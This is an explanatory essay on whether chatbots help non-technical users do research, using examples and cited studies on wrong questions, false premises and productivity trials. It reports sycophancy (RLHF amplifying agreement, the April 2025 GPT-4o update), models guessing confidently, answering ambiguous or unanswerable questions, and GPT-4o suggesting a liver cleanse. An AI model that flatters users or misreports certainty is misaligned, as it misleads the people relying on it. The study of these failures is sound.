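# Do AI chatbots make non-technical users more productive, or give them plausible answers to the wrong question?

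## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Many people now use them for research, including looking things up, analysing figures, weighing evidence and working on problems in fields they never studied. In a February 2026 survey, 42% of US adults said they use chatbots to search for information (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). In the same survey, three in ten adults said they think chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said they think chatbots hurt it (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). These productivity figures measure impressions, and people can feel productive while they work on the wrong thing.

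Suppose a shop owner with no training in data analysis sees monthly sales fall from $40,000 to $34,000 over the autumn. The owner uploads the till records to a chatbot and asks which products account for the $6,000 drop. The chatbot sorts the sales by product and finds that $5,000 of the drop comes from one line of candles, which stopped selling in September. The owner checks the stockroom, sees that the supplier has missed two deliveries, and orders from another supplier.

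Now suppose the same owner is already convinced that online sellers are taking the shop's customers, and asks the chatbot how to win them back. It produces a twelve-page report with market figures, a comparison of delivery charges and a plan for a loyalty card. Every figure may be correct, but the report doesn't address the shop's lack of candles.

The owner in the second case asked a wrong question, meaning a request whose correct answer would not meet the need that prompted it. The resulting report is misdirected output, meaning fluent and possibly accurate work that answers a wrong question. The owner's request contained a false premise, an untrue assumption inside the question, which in this case was that customers had left for online sellers. If the owner had asked only "Why did my sales fall?" and attached no records, that would have been an underspecified request, one that leaves out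 information needed for a proper answer. False premises and missing information can both lead people to ask wrong questions, as can other problems.

A non-technical user is someone without training in the field the task belongs to, or in how AI systems work. The first condition depends on the task, so a surgeon with a question about tax law counts. A research task is work done to find out something the user does not know, through search, analysis, calculation or judgement of evidence, so drafting a wedding speech does not count.

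Productivity here means useful results per unit of time. An owner who gets one sound finding in two hours has been more productive than one who gets four unusable reports in the same time. Page count is therefore a bad measure, and so is speed by itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments on AI assistance, warns that a model can improve measures such as speed without improving anyone's skill, and that fluent or wordy text can by itself raise scores. The time also has to include checking effort, which is the time and work it takes to find out whether the output is correct and relevant. For the candles, checking meant a walk to the stockroom, but checking a legal argument could take longer than the original job.

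### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. Many chatbots can also search the web or run code while answering, then add the results to the text and continue from there.

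After this first training, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how engineers then train the model further on examples of ideal responses. Next, the model writes its own responses, and the engineers rate these against a set of reward signals and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct and whether users like it.

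A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that where a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure will produce confident falsehoods, and that these persist because the usual tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. Human raters also encourage confident answers, since they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

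However, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work showing that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. So a model may have usable information about its own uncertainty that doesn't appear in its written answer. Newer models are right more often, but they write just as smoothly when they are wrong, so readers can't judge accuracy by style.

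### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. It matters for research because users often reveal what answer they expect, as the shop owner did.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace sycophancy to the human ratings used in training. People compare pairs of responses, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give responses that the reward model scores highly. In the idealised version they analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each response by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the response's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time,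 a mild preference among raters leads all agreeing responses to score one point more than correcting ones, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model now agrees about 40% of the time.

To measure how often reward models prefer agreement to correction, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken hint from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average than correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This figure doesn't show how often any commercial chatbot gives in to its users, since companies train on their own reward signals. Where correction scored higher, picking the top-scoring responses made the model less sycophantic.

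Raters may reward agreement with a mistake because they like responses that feel supportive, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as chatbot users do when they click a thumbs-up button.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update in late April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released the update based on their response. It began to withdraw the update within days.

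### Right and wrong questions, right and wrong answers

Statisticians worried about wrong questions long before chatbots. In 1962 John Tukey wrote, in a line that Hand (2023) quotes, that an approximate answer to the right question is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one, "which can always be made precise". Some call the mistake a Type III error, a label that *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) credits to Schwartz and Carpenter. Question and answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations:

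| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right question** (where did the missing sales come from?) | The candles stopped selling in September | The chatbot misreads a column and blames the greeting cards |
| **Wrong question** (how do I win customers back from online sellers?) | An accurate report on online competition | A report on online competition with invented market figures |

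The accurate report on online competition is the hardest of these to notice, because its sources exist, its sums add up, and it will pass any other check the owner is likely to make. The owner will spot the misread column as soon as they look at the greeting cards, and might catch an invented market figure by searching for it. To see that the accurate report doesn't address the shop's problem, the owner would have to doubt the question.

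Peng (2019), in *Tukey, Design Thinking, and Better Questions*, draws a chart with the quality of the question on one axis and the strength of the evidence on the other. In Peng's experience, most people assume that they start with a question of the highest quality and only need the best method for answering it, but they almost always start with a vague question and a vague idea of the method. Peng recommends spending serious effort on the question, trying several approaches and letting the data suggest a better question. A chatbot can make this work much faster, but it can just as easily let someone skip it.

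Even a person who suspects the problem may have trouble proving it. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), which applies research on human error to spreadsheets, distinguishes "Eureka" errors, which are easy to prove, from "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to prove even after somebody has detected them. A wrong total is a Eureka error. Wrongly blaming online sellers is closer to a Cassandra error, because a friend who doubts that explanation has to argue against twelve pages of correct figures. Later events may not settle the question either, because the plan will seem to have worked if Christmas shoppers arrive just after the loyalty card is introduced.

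Better models do not automatically help with this. As accuracy improves, correct figures replace the invented ones in the report, but it still answers the wrong question, and the owner loses a clue that there was a problem. To help, a chatbot would have to challenge the question.

### How studies measure a gain

People who choose to use chatbots differ from people who don't in age, confidence and much else, so simply comparing the two groups cannot show what effect the chatbot had. A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning participants at random to work with or without the chatbot, giving everyone the same task and comparing the results. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything except the chatbot. Uplift is how much better people do with the chatbot than comparable people do without it. The word implies a gain, but *RCTs for Frontier AI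 Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that some trials find none.

Studies compare people who have a chatbot with people who lack one, with trained experts, or with the chatbot working alone. The choice can decide the verdict. Imagine a trial in which shop owners have to find the cause of a fall in sales from a set of till records (the numbers are invented):

| Who does the task | Share who find the cause |
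| --- | --- |
| Owners without a chatbot | 30% |
| Owners with a chatbot | 50% |
| Professional analysts | 80% |
| The chatbot alone, with the records and a clear request | 75% |

Owners with a chatbot do 20 percentage points better than owners without one, and a headline could fairly report this uplift as chatbots making amateurs much better analysts. The same owners fall 30 points short of the professionals, which is a reason not to dismiss an analyst. They also do 25 points worse than the chatbot does without them, which suggests that some of its ability is lost when owners use it. All three readings are valid. The first comparison matters to an owner who could never afford an analyst, and the second to one who is thinking of doing without the analyst they have.

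The comparison with the chatbot alone needs the most care, because someone who already understood the task wrote the clear request the chatbot received. A high score therefore shows what the model can do once a person has framed the question well, which may be what a non-technical user finds difficult.

The other comparisons also have weaknesses. Because experts are expensive, one of the 16 researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed had studied legal work with law students instead of practising lawyers. The group without a chatbot usually has another resource, often a search engine. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults already read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a trial that allows ordinary web search may be comparing more AI with less. Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations can affect how they work.

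Published trial results also nearly always describe a model that users have since replaced, because repeating a trial on a newer model means recruiting new people. Four new frontier models launched while METR (2026), which tests AI systems, ran a single trial in biology. A trial result is specific to the model, date, task and group of people tested.

### The two positions

The optimist's case runs as follows.

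1. What stops an untrained person from doing good research is mostly missing skill: knowing the methods, the vocabulary and the calculations.
2. A chatbot has much of that skill and supplies it on request, in plain language.
3. An expert already has the skill, so the chatbot adds less to an expert's work than to a beginner's.
4. Therefore the unskilled gain most.

The sceptic starts from the parts of research that come before and after the answer.

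1. A useful result takes a right question, a right answer, and some way of telling that the answer is right and to the point.
2. Framing the question and checking the answer both take knowledge of the field.
3. Non-technical users lack that knowledge.
4. A chatbot does not reliably make up for the lack, since it tends to answer the question as asked and to agree with the person asking.
5. Therefore the unskilled get more output without getting more useful results, and the gains go to people who could already judge the work.

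An optimist can accept the sceptic's first premise without weakening the case for chatbots much. The main disagreement is over the fourth, because framing a question and checking the answer are skills too, and if a chatbot supplies them along with the other skills, the sceptic's conclusion fails. Whether it does depends on the model, so what is true of GPT-4o in 2025 may not be true of the models of December 2026.

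The sceptic's second premise is also weaker than it looks, because some answers are easy for anyone to check. The shop owner, for example, could see that the shelf was empty without knowing any statistics. Other answers, such as whether a medical study supports a treatment, are hard to check without training. The optimist could be right about the first kind of task and the sceptic about the second.

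Some of what looks to the sceptic like a lack of training in the field may instead be a lack of practice with chatbots. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably see little uplift, but might succeed at the same question after six months of learning the tool. This is one person's expectation, not a measurement. If the expert is right, users could close that part of the gap in much less time than a degree takes.

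## How a person ends up asking the wrong question, and why a chatbot answers it

A person may ask a question that contains a false premise or leaves out something the answer depends on. They may also ask about an attempted solution instead of the problem, or ask a precise question about the wrong quantity. Every sentence of the chatbot's answer is true in each of the four examples below.

Someone who takes metformin, a common diabetes medicine, asks a chatbot why the US banned it. The chatbot replies that in 2020 the Food and Drug Administration asked several manufacturers to recall some extended-release metformin because tests had found too much NDMA, a probable carcinogen. This is true, but the US never banned metformin, and doctors prescribe it to millions of people. The reply doesn't mention a ban, but a patient could easily think it explains one and stop taking the tablets.

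A person with $10,000 to save asks a chatbot whether an account that pays 4% a year or one that pays 4.5% is better. The chatbot answers that over a year the 4% account pays $400 and the 4.5% account pays $450. The person hasn't mentioned needing the money in six months, or that the 4.5% account charges six months' interest for early withdrawal. After six months, the 4% account would have paid about $200 and the 4.5% account nothing after the charge. Patients make the same mistake, with more at stake, when they leave out symptoms.

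Programmers on help forums call it an XY problem when someone wants X, decides that Y is the way to get it, gets stuck, and asks only about Y. Suppose a charity volunteer wants to total donations by month. The dates are stored in the spreadsheet as text, such as 11/4/2025 and 3/14/2026, so the volunteer decides to pull out the month and asks how to get the first two characters of a cell. The chatbot correctly answers with the formula =LEFT(A2,2). This returns "11" for November but "3/" for March, so the volunteer then asks how to delete the slash. The volunteer needed to know that a spreadsheet can convert the column to real dates and total the donations by month.

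A precise question about the wrong quantity can lead to a Type III error, which the statistician A. W. Kimball called an "error of the third kind" in 1957. Imagine a patient who is choosing where to have an operation and asks which of two hospitals has the lower death rate for it. The chatbot looks up the figures and answers that Riverside loses 1.9% of its patients and St Anne's loses 3.3%, so the patient picks Riverside. The full (invented) figures look like this:

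| | Riverside | St Anne's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk patients | 9 deaths in 900 (1%) | 1 death in 200 (0.5%) |
| High-risk patients | 10 deaths in 100 (10%) | 32 deaths in 800 (4%) |
| All patients | 19 deaths in 1,000 (1.9%) | 33 deaths in 1,000 (3.3%) |

St Anne's is safer for both kinds of patient. Its overall death rate is higher only because it takes most of the difficult cases. The patient asked for the death rate among all patients but needed the rate among people at similar risk.

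A careful reader could catch the metformin mistake from the request alone, and might notice that the savings question leaves out when the person needs the money. The questions about the formula and the hospitals have no visible flaw. Many people want the first two characters of a cell, and a health official might have a good reason to compare overall death rates. A reader can tell that these are the wrong questions only by knowing what the person is trying to do.

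### Reasonable requests that can't help

*Right answers to wrong questions* (Kilian, Elsweiler and Ruthven, 2025) describes what happens when people make requests like these to a person. In December 2016 and January 2017, the researchers interviewed eight information clerks at Munich Airport, all women, with more than 120 years of experience between them. The interviews averaged about 80 minutes and consisted mostly of open questions, such as what requests visitors make. The researchers set out to study airport visitors' information habits in general, but became interested in mistaken requests because the clerks kept describing them.

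Many of the clerks' stories concern flights that one airline sells and another operates. A passenger who bought a ticket from Iberia asks "Where is Iberia?", and the clerk gives directions to Iberia's counter. But Vueling is flying the plane, and its counter is another seven or eight minutes' walk away. One clerk recalled that passengers who had confused Airberlin with Alitalia in this way quite often missed their flights. Other visitors asked the wrong office, or asked at the wrong stage of a process, such as looking for customs to claim a tax refund before checking in.

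According to the clerks, these passengers were sure of their requests and expected a quick answer. Some refused to say where they were flying. When a clerk explained that the federal police deal with visa questions, some passengers didn't believe it, because they were thinking of ordinary police. The clerks' attempts to help annoyed people, but simply answering the question risked annoying them more when they ended up at the wrong counter. The consequences ranged from delays and detours to missed flights.

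All of this comes from the clerks' memories, and clerks probably remember the dramatic cases best. The researchers didn't interview the passengers, measure their confidence or count how many reached the right place. The interviews are good evidence that clear, confident requests can rest on a mistake, but they don't show how often this happens. They also didn't involve chatbots, although Kilian and colleagues cite one similar request from earlier research on a chatbot for welfare benefits.

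Passengers gave up their mistaken ideas more easily when those ideas led to a dead end. One tourist asked for directions to a hotel that the clerk couldn't find. When she asked if he was sure it was in Munich, he realised he had named his hotel in Berlin. Chatbot users will often have nothing to prompt them to reconsider, because a question about the wrong airline, the wrong formula or the wrong death rate still has a good answer.

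The clerks caught mistakes mainly by looking for details that didn't fit together. They couldn't detect a mistake from "Where is Iberia?" alone, but they could if the passenger said they were flying with Iberia to Barcelona, because Iberia flew from Munich only to Madrid. They could also see when a passenger asked for the gate while still holding a suitcase. *Right Answers to Wrong Questions*, Kilian's plain-language account of the research, suggests that anyone who gets a clear, reasonable question from a stranger might ask what the stranger is trying to achieve.

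### What human experts do before they answer

Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025), researchers at Google, studied how experts in other fields do this. For *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, they interviewed 26 people whose jobs involve answering difficult questions from the public. These included 11 health professionals, four attorneys, four librarians, a financial planner, an electrician and a Las Vegas hotel concierge. Each kept a diary of such questions, then discussed them in an hour-long interview.

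When a question was too broad, the experts asked for details, which Freeman and colleagues call zooming in. People often ask the concierge for the best restaurant on the Las Vegas Strip. She asks what type of food they want before she asks about their budget, which rules out fewer restaurants because there are many at every price. The person choosing a savings account needed to be asked a question like this.

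When a question was too narrow or assumed something untrue, the experts broadened the discussion by supplying knowledge the person lacked. A patient with a high white blood cell count had searched the internet and asked a family doctor, "Could I have lymphoma?" The doctor explained the risk factors, none of which the patient had, and together they went through the patient's history to find more likely causes. A prisoner asked his attorney whether he would win a new trial. The attorney thought it more important to ask whether the prisoner was willing to risk the longer sentence that a new trial might bring.

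The experts reframed a question when it hid what the person needed. A receptionist at a veterinary clinic often hears "Is it time to euthanize my pet?" and asks why the owner thinks so. Sometimes the pet has a problem that medication or surgery can fix. When a patient asked a diabetes nurse, "Will I need insulin forever?", the nurse asked why instead of answering directly, and learned that the patient was worried about qualifying for weight-loss medication. Asking the charity volunteer why they wanted the first two characters would have worked too.

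Zooming in works only if the expert can take the question at face value. A chatbot could sensibly ask the patient choosing a hospital which years to cover and whether to include emergency operations, but the patient would still choose the wrong hospital. Kilian and colleagues make a similar objection to the usual ways of repairing unclear searches, such as "Did you mean...?" suggestions, because these help people express what they think they need even when they are wrong about it.

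The 26 experts are a favorable sample of human professionals. Freeman and colleagues chose people who could describe how they handle difficult questions, and nobody checked whether the experts' clients ended up better off. Kilian and colleagues cite research suggesting that reference librarians don't probe questions that look easy to answer. A busy professional may therefore answer the hospital question as the chatbot did.

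### False assumptions in ordinary searches

People may pick up a false premise from a search engine's suggestions. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected questions from Google's "People also ask" box, which lists questions related to a search and adds more whenever someone clicks on one. They searched for the 200 most prescribed medicines in the US and had a program click through the suggestions at random, up to ten questions deep, which produced 4,012 different questions. GPT-5 sorted these using instructions that the researchers had adjusted to match human judgements on a sample. About 16% contained a false assumption, such as that the US has banned metformin. Another 7.5% implied something dangerous, such as taking a dog's trazodone.

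The flawed questions came in clusters. After a question with a false assumption, the next question also contained one 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.9% after a question without one. For dangerous questions, the figures were 20.6% and 6.6%. A program made the clicks, so these numbers describe what Google offers, not how a patient's thinking develops. Someone who clicks on a question with a false assumption is more likely to be shown another.

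Xiong and colleagues then put 536 of the flawed questions to ten models, without any instruction to look for mistakes. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Released | Handled the false assumption | Handled the dangerous intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 2023 | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 86% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 44% | 38% |
| MedGemma 27B | 2025 | 89% | 74% |
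| GPT-5 | 2025 | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 84% | 76% |

GPT-5's lead should be treated with some caution because the model also sorted the questions and graded the answers. Some of the misses are also debatable. Xiong and colleagues fault GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for replying that most healthy adults can take two 400 mg ibuprofen tablets at once. A single 800 mg dose is above the usual over-the-counter limit, but doctors do prescribe it. GPT-4o's answer to a question about how to "flush" statins out of the body is harder to defend. It recommended consulting a doctor, but added that a liver cleanse might help and suggested a drink of lemon juice, olive oil and apple cider vinegar.

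Even with these doubts, the difference between 27% and 91% is large, and a sceptic who relies on results from the older or smaller models will overstate the problem. But the test included only flawed questions, so a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%.

### When the user's mistakes become the chatbot's

A chatbot can also adopt mistakes from a user's draft answer. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, present their experiment as a study of learning, but the participants were 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. They ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then again after discussing the problem with GPT-4o (a 2024 model). The researchers compared the rankings with an expert list that GPT-4o didn't have.

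People who started with better rankings got better advice. On average, a person's first ranking included two items that weren't on the expert list. For each additional wrong item, GPT-4o's recommendation had about a quarter of a wrong item more, on average. Users also tended to end up with worse rankings when GPT-4o repeated more of their errors. Their final scores were about 0.09 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it repeated all of them than when it repeated none. The starting errors weren't randomly assigned, so some of this may have another cause. For example, people who ranked badly may also have explained themselves badly.

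The experiment also tested a remedy. After two of the four tasks, everyone watched a short video about AI, including its tendency to agree with users. Then 28 people learned general tips for writing clear requests, while the other 32 learned to keep their assumptions out of a request and to ask for criticism and evidence. Compared with the general tips, the second kind of training cut the odds that GPT-4o would copy a wrong item into the same position where the user had put it by about three quarters. But GPT-4o still repeated the wrong items somewhere in its list about as often as before, and the final rankings did not detectably improve.

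Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of this copying comes from how language models generate text, not from an effort to please the user. A model builds on the text so far, so an item already in the conversation becomes more likely to appear again. If that's right, asking for honest criticism won't fully solve the problem, because the user's list is still in the text. Getting the chatbot's ranking before showing it one's own might work better, but the researchers haven't yet reported which of the habits they taught made a difference. The experiment is also small and preliminary, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

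### Should the chatbot question the question?

One natural remedy is for the chatbot to ask, as the veterinary receptionist did. Current systems seem to ask for missing information less often than they could. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave models a mix of clear and ambiguous questions. The models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it was ambiguous, but when they simply had to respond, they nearly always answered instead of asking what the user meant. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents.

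*Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an online lesson summarising research on the subject. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, the models often identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. In ordinary use, the Claude models asked for clarification most often, roughly 5% of the time, and most of the others hardly ever did. Training on human ratings may be part of the reason, since raters can easily prefer a response that gives an answer over one that asks a question, even if the question would have led to a better answer later.

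This matters because people often leave things out. *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis of 249,834 real conversations with Anthropic's models. Something went wrong in about half of them. When the user was responsible, it was usually because they hadn't said enough. But the most common pattern involved both the user and the model. The user asked vaguely, the model guessed, and they carried on from the guess. Some people supply the missing details over several messages, but this causes other problems.

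Questioning a false premise is harder than noticing a gap, because the model has to know that the premise is false. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, ran a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The pilot used 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, all from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With an ordinary prompt, the model didn't explicitly contest any of the false premises. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it contested 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

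Qwen2.5-7B, another small 2024 model, did worse, objecting to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models object more often but no better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones.

Because most questions are sound, false alarms can outnumber useful objections. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and judged that about 13 had false premises. If that share holds and Llama-3.1-8B receives 1,000 questions with Wagner's instruction, it would contest about 96 of the 130 false premises and about 496 of the 870 sound questions. The user would get about five needless objections for every useful one. That might be worth it for someone about to stop taking a medicine, but few people would accept it for everyday questions.

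Wang and colleagues compared many ways of catching false premises on several models. They tried special prompts, separate fact-checking steps and, on Qwen2.5-7B, further training with both false-premise and ordinary questions. In nearly every setting, whatever improved the handling of false premises made the handling of sound questions worse. They then combined the two scores according to how common each kind of question is:

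overall score = 0.13 × (score on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (score on sound questions)

By this measure, answering the question directly beat all the special methods. But the formula gives a needless correction the same weight as a missed false premise, and in medicine a missed one can do much more harm. Wang and colleagues also think false premises may be more common when laypeople ask about medicine or law, which would make checking for them more worthwhile.

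They trace the problem to fact-checking, because the models tend to reject whatever they can't confirm. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable model they tested, the results depended heavily on the subject. With web search, it rejected 94% of the false assumptions in general-knowledge questions and accepted 76% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false assumptions but accepted only 31% of the true ones, and that fell to 21% when it reasoned at length first. A cancer patient who asked it to check every assumption in a question would get many bad corrections.

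A model's internal activity may be a better guide to when it should object. Wagner trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether a question had a false premise, and used the instruction to challenge only for questions the classifier flagged. Llama-3.1-8B then contested 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. If 13% of questions were flawed, that would mean about two needless objections for each useful one, instead of five. AI companies could build something like this into their products, but ordinary users have no access to a model's internal activity. The chatbot also has to correct the premise, and when Llama challenged everything, only 47% of the false premises got a correction that passed an automatic check.

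Training can clearly make some difference, because companies' models vary a lot in how often they object to nonsensical questions. Arena, a website that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench, a test of more than 80 models on 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other company's at objecting instead of answering as if the question made sense. The test contains no sensible questions, so it doesn't measure how often the same models object without cause. The three AI models that grade the responses agree with one another about 80% of the time.

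*It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* describes a less encouraging experiment from May 2026, in which Handler, Bedi and Shah deleted the correct option from each of 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions. Five frontier models still picked one of the remaining options between 55% and 81% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often. A prompt that stressed safety reduced the average from roughly 70% to 48%. Exam questions put unusual pressure on a model to choose something, so the rates in ordinary conversation could well be lower. Companies have released newer models since.

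In all these tests, someone who knows the subject can find the flaw by reading the request. But the volunteer's question about the formula and the patient's question about death rates would look sound, so a model that answered them directly would get full marks. Freeman and colleagues argue that tests of AI on expert subjects should also cover how a system works out what the person needs, since most measure only the answer's qualities, such as accuracy and completeness.

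A chatbot could ask every user about their purpose, but most people who want the first two characters of a cell would find this tiresome. Even passengers who needed the question resisted when the airport clerks asked it. It takes less effort for users to state their purpose at the start. "I'm choosing where to have my operation" would give a chatbot a reason to compare patients at similar risk, much as the word "Barcelona" gave the clerks a reason to check the airline. But users who are sure of their question, as the passengers were, may see no reason to add anything.

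## Where chatbots let people do work beyond their training

The evidence for chatbots is strongest when someone asks the right question but lacks the skill to answer it. In several randomized trials, people with a chatbot did unfamiliar work much better than similar people without one, and in some cases nearly as well as specialists.

### Consultants doing data science

One of the most detailed trials took place in March and April 2024 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe asking consultants to do data science work that BCG would normally give to a specialist. They call the consultants nontechnical. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics, though about three in ten considered themselves proficient. One group used ChatGPT with GPT-4, OpenAI's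 latest model at the time, after about 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group had similar training in using Google, Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) and other ordinary resources.

Each consultant did two of three tasks, picked at random, with up to 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to write a program that cleaned and combined two data files, then found the five customers with the highest average cost over a certain period. For the statistics task, consultants looked for mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, and answered questions about charts and probabilities. In the prediction task, they used past results of international football matches to work out how predictable each match was.

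BCG's data scientists designed the tasks with OpenAI so that GPT-4 would be a useful guide but would get the answers wrong if it worked alone. The consultants therefore had to contribute something, whereas in some other trials people with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot by itself. Forty-four BCG data scientists also did the tasks, without AI, and their average score served as the benchmark:

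| Task | Control group | ChatGPT group | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 63 points below the data scientists | 14 below | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 17 |

The ChatGPT group was also about 9 minutes faster on the coding task and 14 minutes faster on the prediction task. The two groups took about the same time on the statistics task.

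The coding scores measure partial progress. Wiles and colleagues had planned to count correct final answers, but only five people with ChatGPT got one, out of 167 who submitted work, and nobody in the control group did. The researchers instead scored how many of the ten necessary steps each person got right, giving more weight to the harder ones. ChatGPT helped people get much further through the job in 90 minutes, but a manager who needed the names of the five customers would rarely have received the right list.

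The comparison with specialists has also become less favourable to the ChatGPT group. In an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, the researchers reported that this group did as well as the data scientists on coding, because chance could explain the remaining 14-point gap. In the newer version, they reject that claim. The data scientists had no AI, so the trial doesn't show how far ahead a specialist with ChatGPT would have been. Several of the researchers worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and BCG paid Wiles as a consultant during the experiment.

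### What dropout could do to the result

Accounts of the BCG trial give three sample sizes. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned 986 consultants to the two groups, 573 began the first survey, and 487 submitted work for both of their tasks.

The 413 people who never began came from both groups in similar numbers, leaving 298 with ChatGPT and 275 without. If similar kinds of people dropped out of each group, their absence can't have made ChatGPT look more helpful than it was. But the result may not apply to all consultants, since those who volunteer for more than three hours of unfamiliar technical work may be keener than their colleagues.

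The 86 people who left later are a bigger concern, because having ChatGPT could have influenced who gave up. About 13% of the ChatGPT group left at this stage, compared with 17% of the control group. The difference was clearest on the coding task, where about 85% of people with ChatGPT submitted something, compared with 78% of those without it.

If the extra people who stayed because of ChatGPT were weak coders, they would pull down the ChatGPT group's average, and the true gain would be more than 49 points; if they were strong coders, it would be less. Wiles and colleagues checked both extremes with a method called Lee bounds. On the coding task, this means removing roughly one in twelve of the ChatGPT group's submissions so that both groups have the same submission rate. Removing the best submissions gives the lowest plausible gain, and removing the worst gives the highest.

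The gain was 47 to 56 points on coding, 19 to 20 on statistics, and 16 to 20 on prediction. These estimates assume that having ChatGPT never made anyone less likely to submit, which seems reasonable here. Dropout among people who started is therefore a poor explanation for the gains.

### Who gains most

Optimists argue that a chatbot supplies skills that beginners lack, so the least skilled people should gain the most. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, between September and November 2025. The lower-education group had finished high school and completed less than half of any later degree, while the higher-education group had completed more than half.

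Everyone read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The task needed no specialist knowledge. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. These are the average scores, in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary) above the lower-education group without AI:

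| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower education | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Higher education | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.24 standard deviations lifts an average person in the lower-education group above about 89% of the people in that group who worked without AI. With AI, the lower-education group did much better than the higher-education group without it. When both groups had AI, the gap between them shrank by about three quarters. Cruces and colleagues think the rest of the gap remained partly because the more educated participants used the assistant somewhat better, for example by giving it more detailed requests.

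At BCG, too, beginners did well on two of the three tasks. These are the gains from ChatGPT, in percentage points, by how much coding people had done before:

| Experience | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never coded | 55 | 31 | 9 |
| Knew the basics | 42 | 17 | 14 |
| Competent coder | 51 | 16 | 27 |

The prediction task reverses the order. It was also the most open-ended task, because people had to decide what made a match predictable and how to measure it. The 9-point gain for people who had never coded is too small to distinguish from no gain. With groups this small, the difference between them and the competent coders could also be due to chance. But the pattern is consistent with the sceptical view that a chatbot helps beginners less when they have to define the problem.

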